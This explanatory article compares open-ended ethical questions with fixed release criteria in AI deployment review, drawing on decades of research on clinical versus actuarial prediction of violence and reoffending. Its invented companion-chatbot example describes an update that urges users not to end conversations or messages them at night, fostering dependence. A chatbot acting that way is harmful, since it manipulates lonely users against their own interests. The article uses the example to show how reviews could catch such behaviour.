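# Open-Ended Ethical Questions and Fixed Decision Rules in AI Deployment Review

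## What is an AI deployment review, and how do questions differ from rules?

An AI deployment review is how an organisation decides whether, and on what conditions, to release or use an AI system or an update to one. Reviewers look for hazards, which are ways the deployed system could cause harm, whether or not anyone has listed them beforehand. They can deliberate over open-ended questions, such as "who could this harm?", which each reviewer answers in their own words and which don't fix a verdict. They can also apply fixed criteria, such as "do not release if the test score exceeds X", which someone wrote before seeing the case and which determine the verdict or nearly determine it. Many organisations do some of both. Psychologists have studied the choice between these two approaches since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in predicting violence, reoffending and illness, and much of the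 field's vocabulary comes from them.

### What a review decides, and who decides it

A review can end in release, release with conditions, delay or refusal. Conditions usually limit who gets the system or what it may do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) has examples of both. The company opened Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's own records, only to selected adult users in the United States. It released Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and books meetings, first to a limited programme and three months later to everyone. Copilot Cowork needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything.

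Some companies have a formal power to delay releases. OpenAI (2025) says in an update on its voluntary commitments that a committee of its board can hold back a major release until safety concerns are resolved. In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft pledges to pause deployment when it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. A pause with no end date is hard to tell from a refusal. Details of outright refusals seldom become public, though Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications.

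Who sits on the review depends on the industry. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners, eight of whom had a review board at work. One health board consisted of clinicians. Another had to include a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader. The two finance boards drew on model risk officers, who check the firm's models. Five of the eight boards could stop a project, and three could only advise. A finance firm might clear a low-risk tool almost at once, while review of a tool for use alongside electronic health records could take more than a year.

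At the companies that build the most capable models, executives make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risks, the board and the trust must both approve.

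Most reviews cover something much smaller than a frontier model. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns it a set of requirements. Just over 450 cases in the same period went through a closer "Sensitive Use" review, which applies when a system could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

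Meta's reviewers used to ask open questions about new features of Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), a public radio report, gives examples, including "Could it cause harm to minors?" Meta has since told Fortune (2025) that it uses technology for low-risk decisions and human expertise for novel or complex ones. Sorting decisions this way is itself a small review. If a dangerous feature is labelled "low-risk", the people who ask the open questions may never see it.

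A chatbot update falls somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. It had shipped five major updates to a single model in about a year. Staff ran automated tests on each candidate, and experienced colleagues spent time talking to it, which the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users, could block the launch. A small share of the public then tried the new version. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI also checked for severe risks such as help with bioweapons. Labs commonly compare such results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards.

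### One concern, written three ways

Suppose that a company runs a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend. Its developers have an update ready. The new version remembers earlier conversations and writes more warmly, and someone on the review team worries that lonely users will come to lean on it and let other people go. The company is invented but the worry is ordinary: Microsoft lists emotional dependency among the risks of conversational AI. The team could write the worry down in any of these forms:

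- **An open-ended question.** "Who might come to depend on this update in a way that hurts them, and how would we find out?"
- **A rated item on a list.** "Encourages dependence: score 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present, 2 if definitely present. Count it as present if the chatbot discourages users from ending a conversation or from seeing other people."
- **A fixed criterion.** "Run 500 scripted conversations in which the user tries to say goodbye. Do not release if the chatbot urges the user to stay in more than 10 of them."

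The open question lets a reviewer raise something nobody scripted, such as how a chatbot's memory failure would affect a widow who has given it her late husband's name. But a tired reviewer can also write "none foreseen" and move on. The rated item requires every reviewer to consider dependence and to mean roughly the same thing by it. But a score of 2 has no consequence of its own, so the team still has to decide how much it matters beside good scores elsewhere. Under the fixed criterion, eleven pushy replies to goodbyes hold back the update, whoever is reviewing it. But the criterion covers only goodbyes, so a chatbot that politely lets people leave and then messages them at three in the morning would pass.

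### Collecting and combining

In every review, reviewers decide what information to collect and then combine it to reach a verdict. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, compared experts and formulas on the second job, combining information. They distinguished two methods, which can use the same facts. A person using the "clinical" method combines the facts by informal thought, perhaps after discussion with colleagues, while a person using the "mechanical" method puts them through an equation or some other explicit procedure.

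People often standardise one job and leave the other alone. In the survey *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, 76% of clinicians agreed that standardised, well-validated assessment methods are important, yet 80% said that they combined the resulting data using their clinical experience. Only 11% used a statistical method. Since either job can be open or fixed, there are four kinds of review. For the companion chatbot they might look like this:

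| | Open combining | Fixed combining |
|---|---|---|
| **Open collecting** | Reviewers raise whatever worries them and talk until they reach a verdict. | Reviewers raise whatever worries them and score each hazard. If two of them score the same hazard "severe", the update stays back. |
| **Fixed collecting** | Reviewers rate the same fifteen items, then reach a verdict by judgment. | Testers run the same tests every time, and preset limits give the verdict. |

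Unstructured judgment belongs in the top left. An expert chooses what to consider and how to weigh it in each case. The name is a little misleading, as Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014) point out in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, because a psychiatrist may well follow some structure, but that structure varies between psychiatrists and perhaps between patients.

Structured professional judgment belongs in the bottom left. An expert rates a fixed list of factors, then reaches the overall verdict by judgment rather than by adding up the ratings. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* takes the method's steps from the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues. The assessor checks for the listed factors, gathers information, considers which factors matter in this case, describes how they could lead to harm, plans how to reduce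 the risk, and reports a conclusion. For the chatbot, the description of harm might read "adults who live alone, within three months, gradual withdrawal from friends, moderate severity". The list is not entirely fixed, because assessors may add factors specific to the case. The HCR-20, a widely used list of this kind for violence, does not add up the scores because its developers thought that one factor alone could sometimes justify a verdict of high risk.

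An actuarial rule, in the bottom right, is a formula, derived from past cases with known outcomes, that turns rated factors into a risk estimate. The top right has no established name. A board that votes does not necessarily belong there, because voting only fixes how the reviewers' opinions are counted, and each reviewer may still have reached an opinion by unstructured judgment.

Real methods vary in how much of the work they fix in advance. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide the work into four steps: identifying risk factors, measuring them, combining the measurements and producing the final estimate. The first two steps are collecting information, and the last two are combining it. Plain clinical judgment fixes none of the steps, a memory-aid list of factors fixes only the first, and the HCR-20 fixes two. Some instruments fix three. They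 produce a score, but their developers want a professional to review the case afterwards, in case it has a rare feature that no formula could include. If the professional departs from the rule's verdict, that is an override. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, the best-known instrument that fixes all four steps, does not allow overrides. Its developers meant it to replace existing practice, not to supplement it.

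### Policy lines and actuarial rules

The limit of 10 pushy replies in 500, also in the bottom right of the table, is a policy line, which is easy to confuse with an actuarial rule. Someone picked it because it seemed strict enough to protect users and loose enough for a decent product to pass. Speed limits are policy lines too, and they are still useful. But reviewers can't tell from the limit how many users an update with 11 pushy replies would harm.

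An actuarial rule would provide that information, but it would take far more work to build. *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?* explains that the developers of such a tool weight each item in advance, and the evaluator adds up the items and looks up the total in a table of norms. To build one for companion chatbots, the company would need records of several hundred earlier updates, a reliable account of which ones hurt people, and a formula fitted to those records. It could then report that, for example, 12% of past updates with a given score caused harm. Someone would still have to decide whether 12% is too much. Virginia's legislators made such a choice for sexually violent offenders. Skeem and Monahan note that the state's statute names the risk instrument that evaluators must use and the score at which commitment proceedings may continue.

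Most AI release criteria are policy lines. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, preset levels of test performance indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The tests measure proxies for the risk, and the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Anthropic words most of its thresholds as descriptions, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make certain weapons, and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed them. Neither company presents its thresholds as formulas fitted to the harm that earlier releases did. Grove and Meehl count both fitted formulas and policy lines as mechanical, even a cutoff chosen arbitrarily, so a result about "mechanical prediction" need not hold for any particular release criterion.

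### Counting a review's mistakes

To compare reviews, we have to count their errors. The figures below are Roychowdhury and Adshead's for 1,000 imaginary psychiatric patients. Here we apply them to 1,000 imaginary launches and assume that someone knows how each would have turned out.

| | Would cause harm | Would cause no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review blocks it** | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| **Review clears it** | 10 | 810 | 820 |
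| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that would turn out harmful (100 in 1,000, or 10%). The **hit rate**, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of harmful launches that the review blocks (90 in 100, or 90%). The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless launches that it blocks (90 in 900, or 10%). The **predictive value** of a block is the share of blocked launches that would have been harmful (90 in 180, or 50%).

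The review is more useful than a coin toss, to which Roychowdhury and Adshead compare that last figure. A coin would block about 500 launches, and only about 50 of those, a tenth, would be harmful, whereas half of the launches the review blocks are harmful. Still, predictive value falls quickly as harm gets rarer. If 10 launches in 1,000 were harmful and the review worked as well as before, it would catch 9 of them and wrongly block 99 others, so about 8% of its blocks would be right.

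**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a review ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The review in the table has an AUC of 0.9, and this would be the same in the version where only 8% of its blocks are right, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. AUC also does not show where on the ranking to set the cutoff.

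### Rubber-stamping

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when most launches are harmless. A board that approved all 1,000 launches in the table would be right 900 times but have a hit rate of zero.

Rubber-stamping is roughly when a review still runs and records approvals but no longer changes what the organisation releases. The usual measures of a board's work do not detect it. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues heard about counted their reviews and approvals, but a board can approve many submissions without reading them. One finance board treated the absence of public failures as success, and no interviewee could name a level at which a board would count as successful.

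However, a long run of approvals does not prove that a board is rubber-stamping. Developers who expect a serious review may fix the worst faults before they submit, in which case the review does change what gets released. To tell an effective review from a rubber stamp, one would have to know what the board would have done with a bad submission. A board can rubber-stamp whether it uses questions or rules. The companion chatbot's reviewers could discuss dependence every month and still clear every update, or they could keep their limit on pushy goodbyes but raise it from 10 to 20 when an update scores 14.

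## Do statistical rules predict harm better than expert judgment?

On average they do, though by less than their keenest supporters suggest, and a good deal of the evidence is old and flawed.

### Meehl's narrow question

The modern argument goes back to *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. At the time, psychologists disagreed about whether statistics could reveal anything about an individual. Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, and the causes lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill took the opposite view, arguing that if every patient really were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, because they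 can rely only on what happened to earlier patients. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, places Meehl between the two but closer to Hill.

Meehl made the question narrow enough to test. He asked whether an expert or a formula, given the same facts, is right more often when predicting something with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, and he never proposed to do away with them.

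He found 20 studies that had made the comparison. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, according to Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*

The earliest study concerned parole in Illinois. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about a prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess gave one point for each favourable fact and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men:

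| | Correct when predicting that a man would keep parole | Correct when predicting that he would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The points did as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. They also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". This is not a large advantage, but using the points required only addition.

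Meehl accepted the objection that an expert may notice something the formula leaves out. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, which the data on past Fridays don't include. Meehl proposed recording each time a clinician claims that a case is different and checking how often the clinician is right.

### How often the formula wins

Many researchers have repeated the comparison since 1954. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than expert judgment. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

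Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second large meta-analysis in 2006. They put the advantage of statistical methods at 13% overall and 17% for violence or crime, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Recht gives the wins, ties and losses from both:

| | Formula clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
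|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 predictions | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Statistical formulas rarely predict worse than experts, but they often predict only about as well. Equal accuracy may be reason enough to use an existing formula, since applying it takes little time or money, but it is a weaker reason to build a new one.

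The averages also combine very different situations. Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had only an interview, and the gap narrowed when they knew the base rate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked both sides to be more moderate.

### Why consistency helps

Unlike a formula, people don't always give the same answer when they get the same facts, and this inconsistency makes their predictions less accurate even when their general beliefs are correct.

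Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend. A rule that predicts "won't reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. A parole officer who knows that about 30 in 100 such prisoners reoffend uses intuition to pick 30 who will. If that intuition is no better than chance, about 9 of those 30 will reoffend and about 49 of the other 70 won't, so the officer is right about 58 times. The officer knows the group's reoffending rate and does worse than the rule only because of treating identical cases differently.

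Inconsistency also makes probability forecasts less accurate. A common way to measure accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the man reoffended and 0 if he didn't. Lower scores are better. If 30 of the 100 men reoffend, forecasting 0.3 for each man gives an average score of 0.21. An officer who wavers at random between 0.1 and 0.5, half the time each, can expect an average score of 0.25. The officer's average forecast is still 0.3, so the extra 0.04 comes from the wavering.

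Recht proves the general version with a standard argument from decision theory. Sort the cases into groups that share the same recorded facts, x. Each group has n cases out of a total of N, and a share q of them end in harm. If S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y, then

average score = sum over all groups of (n/N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

For a given scoring method, the best prediction for a group depends only on how often that group came to harm, because nothing inside the square brackets refers to an individual. Under the Brier score, the best prediction is that frequency, q.

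A second advantage of formulas is that they give each fact the same weight every time. An officer who has just read about a released burglar may count burglary heavily this week and forget about it by next month. Experts can also weigh facts badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) covers parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with the seriousness of crimes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Past heroin use alone had a correlation of 0.45.

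Finally, a formula uses only the factors on its list, so a prisoner's good suit or awkward manner, which may sway an interviewer, can't change a total of 21 points.

Recht calls the comparison rigged, because scoring predictions by their average success, on facts that a machine can read, nearly guarantees that the statistical rule will win. The proof also concerns the best possible rule, which people could know for certain only after seeing every outcome. In practice, they have to estimate q from past cases, which may be too few or come from a population that has since changed. Fixed weights are a drawback when conditions change, and Recht notes that hospitals may leave a risk assessment unchanged for decades although it goes out of date within years.

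It is also unclear how much of the measured advantage comes from consistency. A 2021 review by Viljoen and colleagues lists several other possible explanations, none of which researchers had adequately tested. A risk assessment tool may direct people to the right facts, weigh those facts better, or stop a first impression from biasing the rest of the assessment.

### How good is the evidence?

Early critics overstated how poorly experts predicted harm. In 1974 two of them compared psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness to coin flips. In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five existing studies and estimated that clinicians were accurate at most a third of the time. The American Psychiatric Association used these findings to argue in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the US Supreme Court rejected the argument.

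But a figure like "a third" depends heavily on how rare violence is. In 1994, Douglas Mossman reanalysed the early research using AUC, which avoids this problem, and found that clinicians did modestly better than chance but not as well as actuarial methods.

Research on unaided judgment then almost stopped, while developers had produced more than 400 risk assessment tools by 2010. But in 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr objected that most studies comparing formulas with experts came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis and business failure, and had little to do with judges predicting crime.

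For their 2021 umbrella review (a review of reviews), Viljoen and colleagues found nine reviews that compared structured and unstructured predictions of offending, then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgment behind them. They rated 41 of the 46 studies (89%) at high risk of bias. Nearly two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and only 12 compared experts with a risk assessment tool on the same people. Starr's criticism also has some merit. The meta-analyses by Grove's and Ægisdóttir's teams each included ten or fewer studies of offending, so the 17% advantage for violence and crime is based on few studies.

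Several of the faults would make experts look worse than they are, or formulas better:

- **Release decisions stood in for predictions.** In 19 of the 46 studies, researchers inferred the expert's opinion from a legal decision. If an official recommended release, they assumed that the official thought the person low-risk. But a judge also thinks about blame and about whether the jail has room. Only 15 studies recorded an explicit judgment of risk.
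- **Experts acted on their predictions.** Most of the unstructured judgments came from professionals at work, while researchers made all the structured ratings purely for research. A psychiatrist who expects violence may prevent it, for example by changing the patient's treatment, and the prediction then counts as an error.
- **Some researchers tested formulas on the cases used to build them.** This is like giving students the exam that they practised on. In Mossman's data, statistical models had an AUC of 0.89 on their original cases and only 0.71 on new ones.

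Viljoen and colleagues still expected the tools to be more accurate. But they objected that no one had shown this properly, so they registered a plan for a better meta-analysis before carrying it out.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgments. These 31 studies contained 169 effect sizes and 45,673 judgments of risk. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for risk of bias, and it held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

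This answers the most serious complaints. Every study concerned offending and tested both the experts and the tools, so the tools' advantage can't come from comparing different sets of studies. The answer is incomplete because a statistical adjustment can't remove a fault that nearly all the studies share. But someone who still thinks that unaided experts predict crime as well as the tools do now has to explain why a publicly planned analysis that checked for bias found otherwise.

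### Untrained people against the software

A much-discussed experiment seemed to contradict this. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65%.

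This result counts against COMPAS more than against rules in general. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only two facts about each defendant predicted nearly as well as COMPAS. Perhaps the people did well because it was easy to get close to the best accuracy anyone could achieve on the task.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that other features of the experiment had helped the participants. The descriptions contained only sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences, so someone had already picked out the useful facts. About half the defendants reoffended, which favours people who often predict reoffending. After each answer, the participants learned whether they had been right.

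They ran the experiment again with 645 people, varying these conditions. With the original cases and feedback after every answer, they nearly reproduced the original result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. When they asked only about violent crime, for which police rearrested 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People with feedback reached 83% by their last ten answers, and people without it reached 60%.

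A rule that predicted "no" for everyone would also have scored 89%, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. The people without feedback scored far lower because they predicted violence too often. Repeatedly reading the true base rate made little difference. Those who saw their own mistakes gradually learned to answer "yes" less often.

Feedback of this kind is rare outside experiments. A judge may never hear what became of a defendant, and a parole board can't find out how the prisoners it refused would have behaved. Lin and colleagues suggest recording judges' estimates and regularly showing them the outcomes. This could stop judges from predicting too much crime, but Lin and colleagues are less hopeful that it would help judges tell which defendants are riskier.

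The researchers also showed some participants ten additional risk factors, including some about work and drug use, for two other groups of offenders. A statistical model ranked the offenders better with these facts than without them. People hardly improved, but they did no worse. Reviewers can therefore receive more good evidence and make little use of it. The experiment didn't test the effect of irrelevant details, since all ten factors were relevant.

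None of the participants were experts, so the experiments are limited evidence about psychiatrists or judges. But Lin and colleagues cite several studies of judges and correctional officers in which the tools also beat the professionals.

### When designers test their own tools

A tool's accuracy also seems to depend on who measures it. Singh, Grann and Fazel reported in 2013 that studies by a tool's own designers found predictive accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did. According to Palo Alto University, none of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest.

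"Twice as high" refers to the odds ratio, so the difference in accuracy is smaller than it sounds. If a tool flags 71% of the people who will offend and 29% of those who won't, a tool with half its odds ratio would flag about 63% and 37%. That drop of roughly eight points is still close to the whole average advantage that Grove and colleagues found for formulas over experts. If all the comparisons with experts had been done by the tools' designers, the designers' involvement might account for most of the gap.

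Burghart (2025), in *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of tools that police use, covering 256,125 people. Developers again reported notably better results than independent researchers. The overall AUC was 0.67, so the tools would rank a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender about two times in three.

Some of this may have an innocent explanation, since designers know their tool well and may train its users more carefully. But an organisation that buys the tool will have its own staff do the scoring, so the independent figure is the better guide to how the tool will perform there.

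### How large is the advantage?

A tool can predict violence better than an expert and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. A 2012 meta-analysis that Palo Alto University describes pooled 73 samples, covering 24,827 people. Of those the violence tools classed as high-risk, 41% went on to commit violence. Of those classed as low-risk, 91% did not, so the tools were much better at identifying people who would not be violent.

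For the size of the advantage itself, the most useful figures come from Lin and colleagues, who designed neither of the existing tools that they tested. One of their groups consisted of people on probation, 9% of whom later went back behind bars. Picture 1,000 such people and an agency that can closely supervise half of them. Without supervision, 90 of the 1,000 will be locked up again. Here is how many of those 90 would be among the 500 that the agency watches, depending on who chooses:

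| Who chooses the 500 | How many of the 90 they include |
|---|---|
| A random draw | 45 |
| Untrained people, with the fuller descriptions and no feedback | about 52 |
| The LSI-R, a widely used risk assessment tool | about 67 |
| The researchers' own statistical model | about 72 |

The tool finds about 15 people whom the untrained judges miss, without any extra supervisors. The model deserves a little more suspicion because the researchers built it themselves, though they tested it on cases they had not used to fit it.

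This was one of the rules' better results. In another group, 29% reoffended, so the agency would be looking for 290 people in 1,000. It would find about 165 of them using the untrained judges, 180 using the LSI-R, 191 using the model and 145 by random draw. With the shorter descriptions, people generally did about as well as the tools. Even in the first group, the best of the four methods would leave 18 of the 90 unwatched.

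## Does judgment guided by a fixed list match a formula, and do overrides help?

In most comparisons, experts who rate a fixed list of factors and then make their own judgment predict violence about as well as an actuarial rule. Experts who are given a rule's prediction and override it in cases they choose usually make the predictions less accurate. Both methods combine a fixed procedure with human judgment, so the difference in accuracy needs an explanation.

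### An assessment with the HCR-20

The HCR-20 is the most studied example of structured professional judgment. Ten of its 20 factors are historical, such as past violence, trouble keeping a job and substance use. Five clinical factors cover the person's present state of mind, and the other five cover how well people can manage the risk in future.

Suppose that a secure hospital is deciding whether to discharge a man who stabbed his neighbour four years ago, believing that the neighbour was poisoning him. Under the current version of the HCR-20, the assessment might go like this:

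1. The assessor reads the hospital and police files, interviews the man and talks to his brother.
2. She marks each factor as present, partly present or absent. Past violence is present. So is trouble with employment, since he has lost three jobs.
3. She marks how relevant each factor is to this man's violence. The lost jobs seem to have had nothing to do with the stabbing, so their relevance is low. His habit of stopping his medication is highly relevant.
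4. She explains the violence. Without medication he becomes afraid of the people who live near him, and drinking makes him more likely to act on the fear.
5. She imagines how it could happen again. He might move into a flat alone, miss two injections over the winter and threaten whoever lives upstairs.
6. She plans how to prevent that, perhaps with supported housing, a nurse who visits weekly and an agreement about what happens if he misses an appointment.
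7. She gives a summary rating of low, moderate or high risk.

*Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) has boxes for presence and relevance but no numbers to add up. Assessors who follow the manual "derive an individual theory of risk", according to *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk* (Chevalier, 2017).

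A summary rating reflects both how likely violence is and how much intervention the case needs, so it is not quite a probability. Someone who rates a case "high" is partly asking for staff and money.

Researchers have tested some of these steps far more than others. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* mentions more than 200 evaluations of the previous version. But *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of 206 papers, found that 92% of the studies of that version relied on summed ratings, which assessors are not supposed to use. None of 21 studies of the current version examined the scenarios or the management plans. Those steps are a large part of the reason to choose the method over a formula, so its main practical advantage is still mostly assumed.

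### Structured judgment against actuarial tools

Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) did test the summary rating in *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*. Two trained clinicians read the files of 100 patients who had been found not guilty because of a mental disorder and later released from hospital. The clinicians rated every factor 0, 1 or 2 and then judged each patient to be at low, moderate or high risk. Over the next three and a half years or so, 22 of the patients attacked or threatened someone. The summary ratings had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the type of violence, and improved on predictions from the numerical scores alone.

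The clinicians both rated 50 of the patients. They gave the same summary rating to 35 and never disagreed by more than one level. They agreed much less about the five factors concerning the future, and their agreement on one of these was close to chance. Douglas and Hart helped write the HCR-20, so they had a stake in the result. Two careful raters with extensive files also differ considerably from the staff of a busy ward.

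Larger reviews mostly found little difference between structured and actuarial tools. Guy (2008), in *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach for assessing risk*, collected 113 reports. In 44 samples, researchers used both kinds of tool on the same people, and neither was clearly better.

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2011), in *A comparative study of violence risk assessment tools*, compared nine tools using 68 studies of 25,980 people. The most accurate was the SAVRY, a structured judgment tool. The least accurate were the LSI-R, an actuarial tool, and a personality scale that assessors often use to predict crime. But the SAVRY predicts violence by young people, while the LSI-R predicts general offending by adults, so the difference in accuracy may have little to do with judgment.

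The meta-analysis of 73 samples that Palo Alto University describes, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), found no evidence that accuracy depended on whether a tool was structured or actuarial. But only one of its four violence tools was actuarial, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Fazel and colleagues counted everyone the violence tools rated moderate or high risk as a predicted offender. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 320 will be violent, the median rate in those samples, the tools would flag 294 of the 320 and 435 of the 680 who won't be violent. About 40% of the flagged people would be violent, and about 90% of the others would not. These figures are close to the reported medians of 41% and 91%, so the 41% covers everyone rated moderate or high, not just the high-risk group. Fazel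 and colleagues concluded that the tools could help to screen out low-risk people but should not decide detention or release on their own.

The main contrary evidence comes from research on sexual offending. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, pooled 79 samples and found that actuarial tools predicted best and unstructured judgment worst, with structured judgment in between and quite variable. Adding up factors chosen for theoretical reasons worked about as well as using formulas built from past cases. A sensible list may therefore achieve much of a formula's accuracy even when nobody has the records to fit one.

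Their larger 2009 analysis, whose figures Chevalier gives, included the SVR-20, a structured list for sexual violence. The sum of the SVR-20's ratings predicted reoffending as well as the actuarial tools did. The evaluators' own summary judgments predicted it less well, so the final step of judgment lost some of the list's accuracy. Converted to AUC, the difference is roughly 0.68 for the sum against 0.63 for the judgments.

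For people leaving forensic hospitals, the evidence is weak on both sides. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, found that the HCR-20 and the actuarial Violence Risk Appraisal Guide each had an AUC of 0.69. The HCR-20's ten historical factors alone reached 0.72. The margins of error overlap, but the other ten factors seem to have added little to the ranking. They may still be worth rating because, unlike the historical factors, they include problems a nurse can help with, such as a patient's current drinking.

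Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. Only one study checked whether the predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, so a tool could have exaggerated everyone's risk without most of the researchers noticing. The reviewers admit that their checklist, which comes from general medicine, may be too strict for research on crime. Even so, finding that two poorly tested tools perform equally well gives little reassurance about either.

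### Does the final judgment add anything?

An assessor could skip the summary rating if it only repeated the sum of the factors. Chevalier tested this with 69 samples, covering 10,871 people, in which researchers had recorded both. The average AUC was 0.701 for the summary ratings and 0.698 for the sums. The two differed significantly in only eight samples, five favouring the summary rating and three the sum, and chance alone would produce about four such differences.

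So on average the judgment did not reduce accuracy, which is better than the history of unaided experts would suggest. In all three of the collection's samples that used the SVR-20, the summary rating did slightly better than the sum. That makes Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's result look less like a general rule, although none of the three differences was large enough to rule out chance.

The judgment also contained some information that the sum did not. Across the 23 samples where Chevalier could check, the rating still predicted violence among people with the same total. A rating one level higher, such as moderate instead of low, roughly doubled the odds. If 20% of the people with a certain total and a low rating turned violent, about 33% of those with the same total and a moderate rating would.

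The ratings add information without being more accurate because the assessor contributes insight but loses detail. A summary rating has only three levels, while an HCR-20 total can range from 0 to 40. The best prediction would probably use both the rating and the total.

Assessments done for real decisions were less accurate than those done only for research. The summary ratings had AUCs of about 0.66 for the former and 0.71 for the latter. In the eight American samples, the ratings and the sums both had AUCs of only 0.59. Chevalier suggests that police officers and nurses may have done more of the real-world assessments, while graduate clinicians with special training may have done more of the research ones.

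Actuarial rules can still disagree with one another. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) describes an earlier study that applied five common actuarial tools to 262 sex offenders. In only 20 cases did all five rate the man high-risk or all five rate him low-risk. An organisation that decides individual cases by formula therefore still needs judgment to choose the formula.

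### What happens when people override a score

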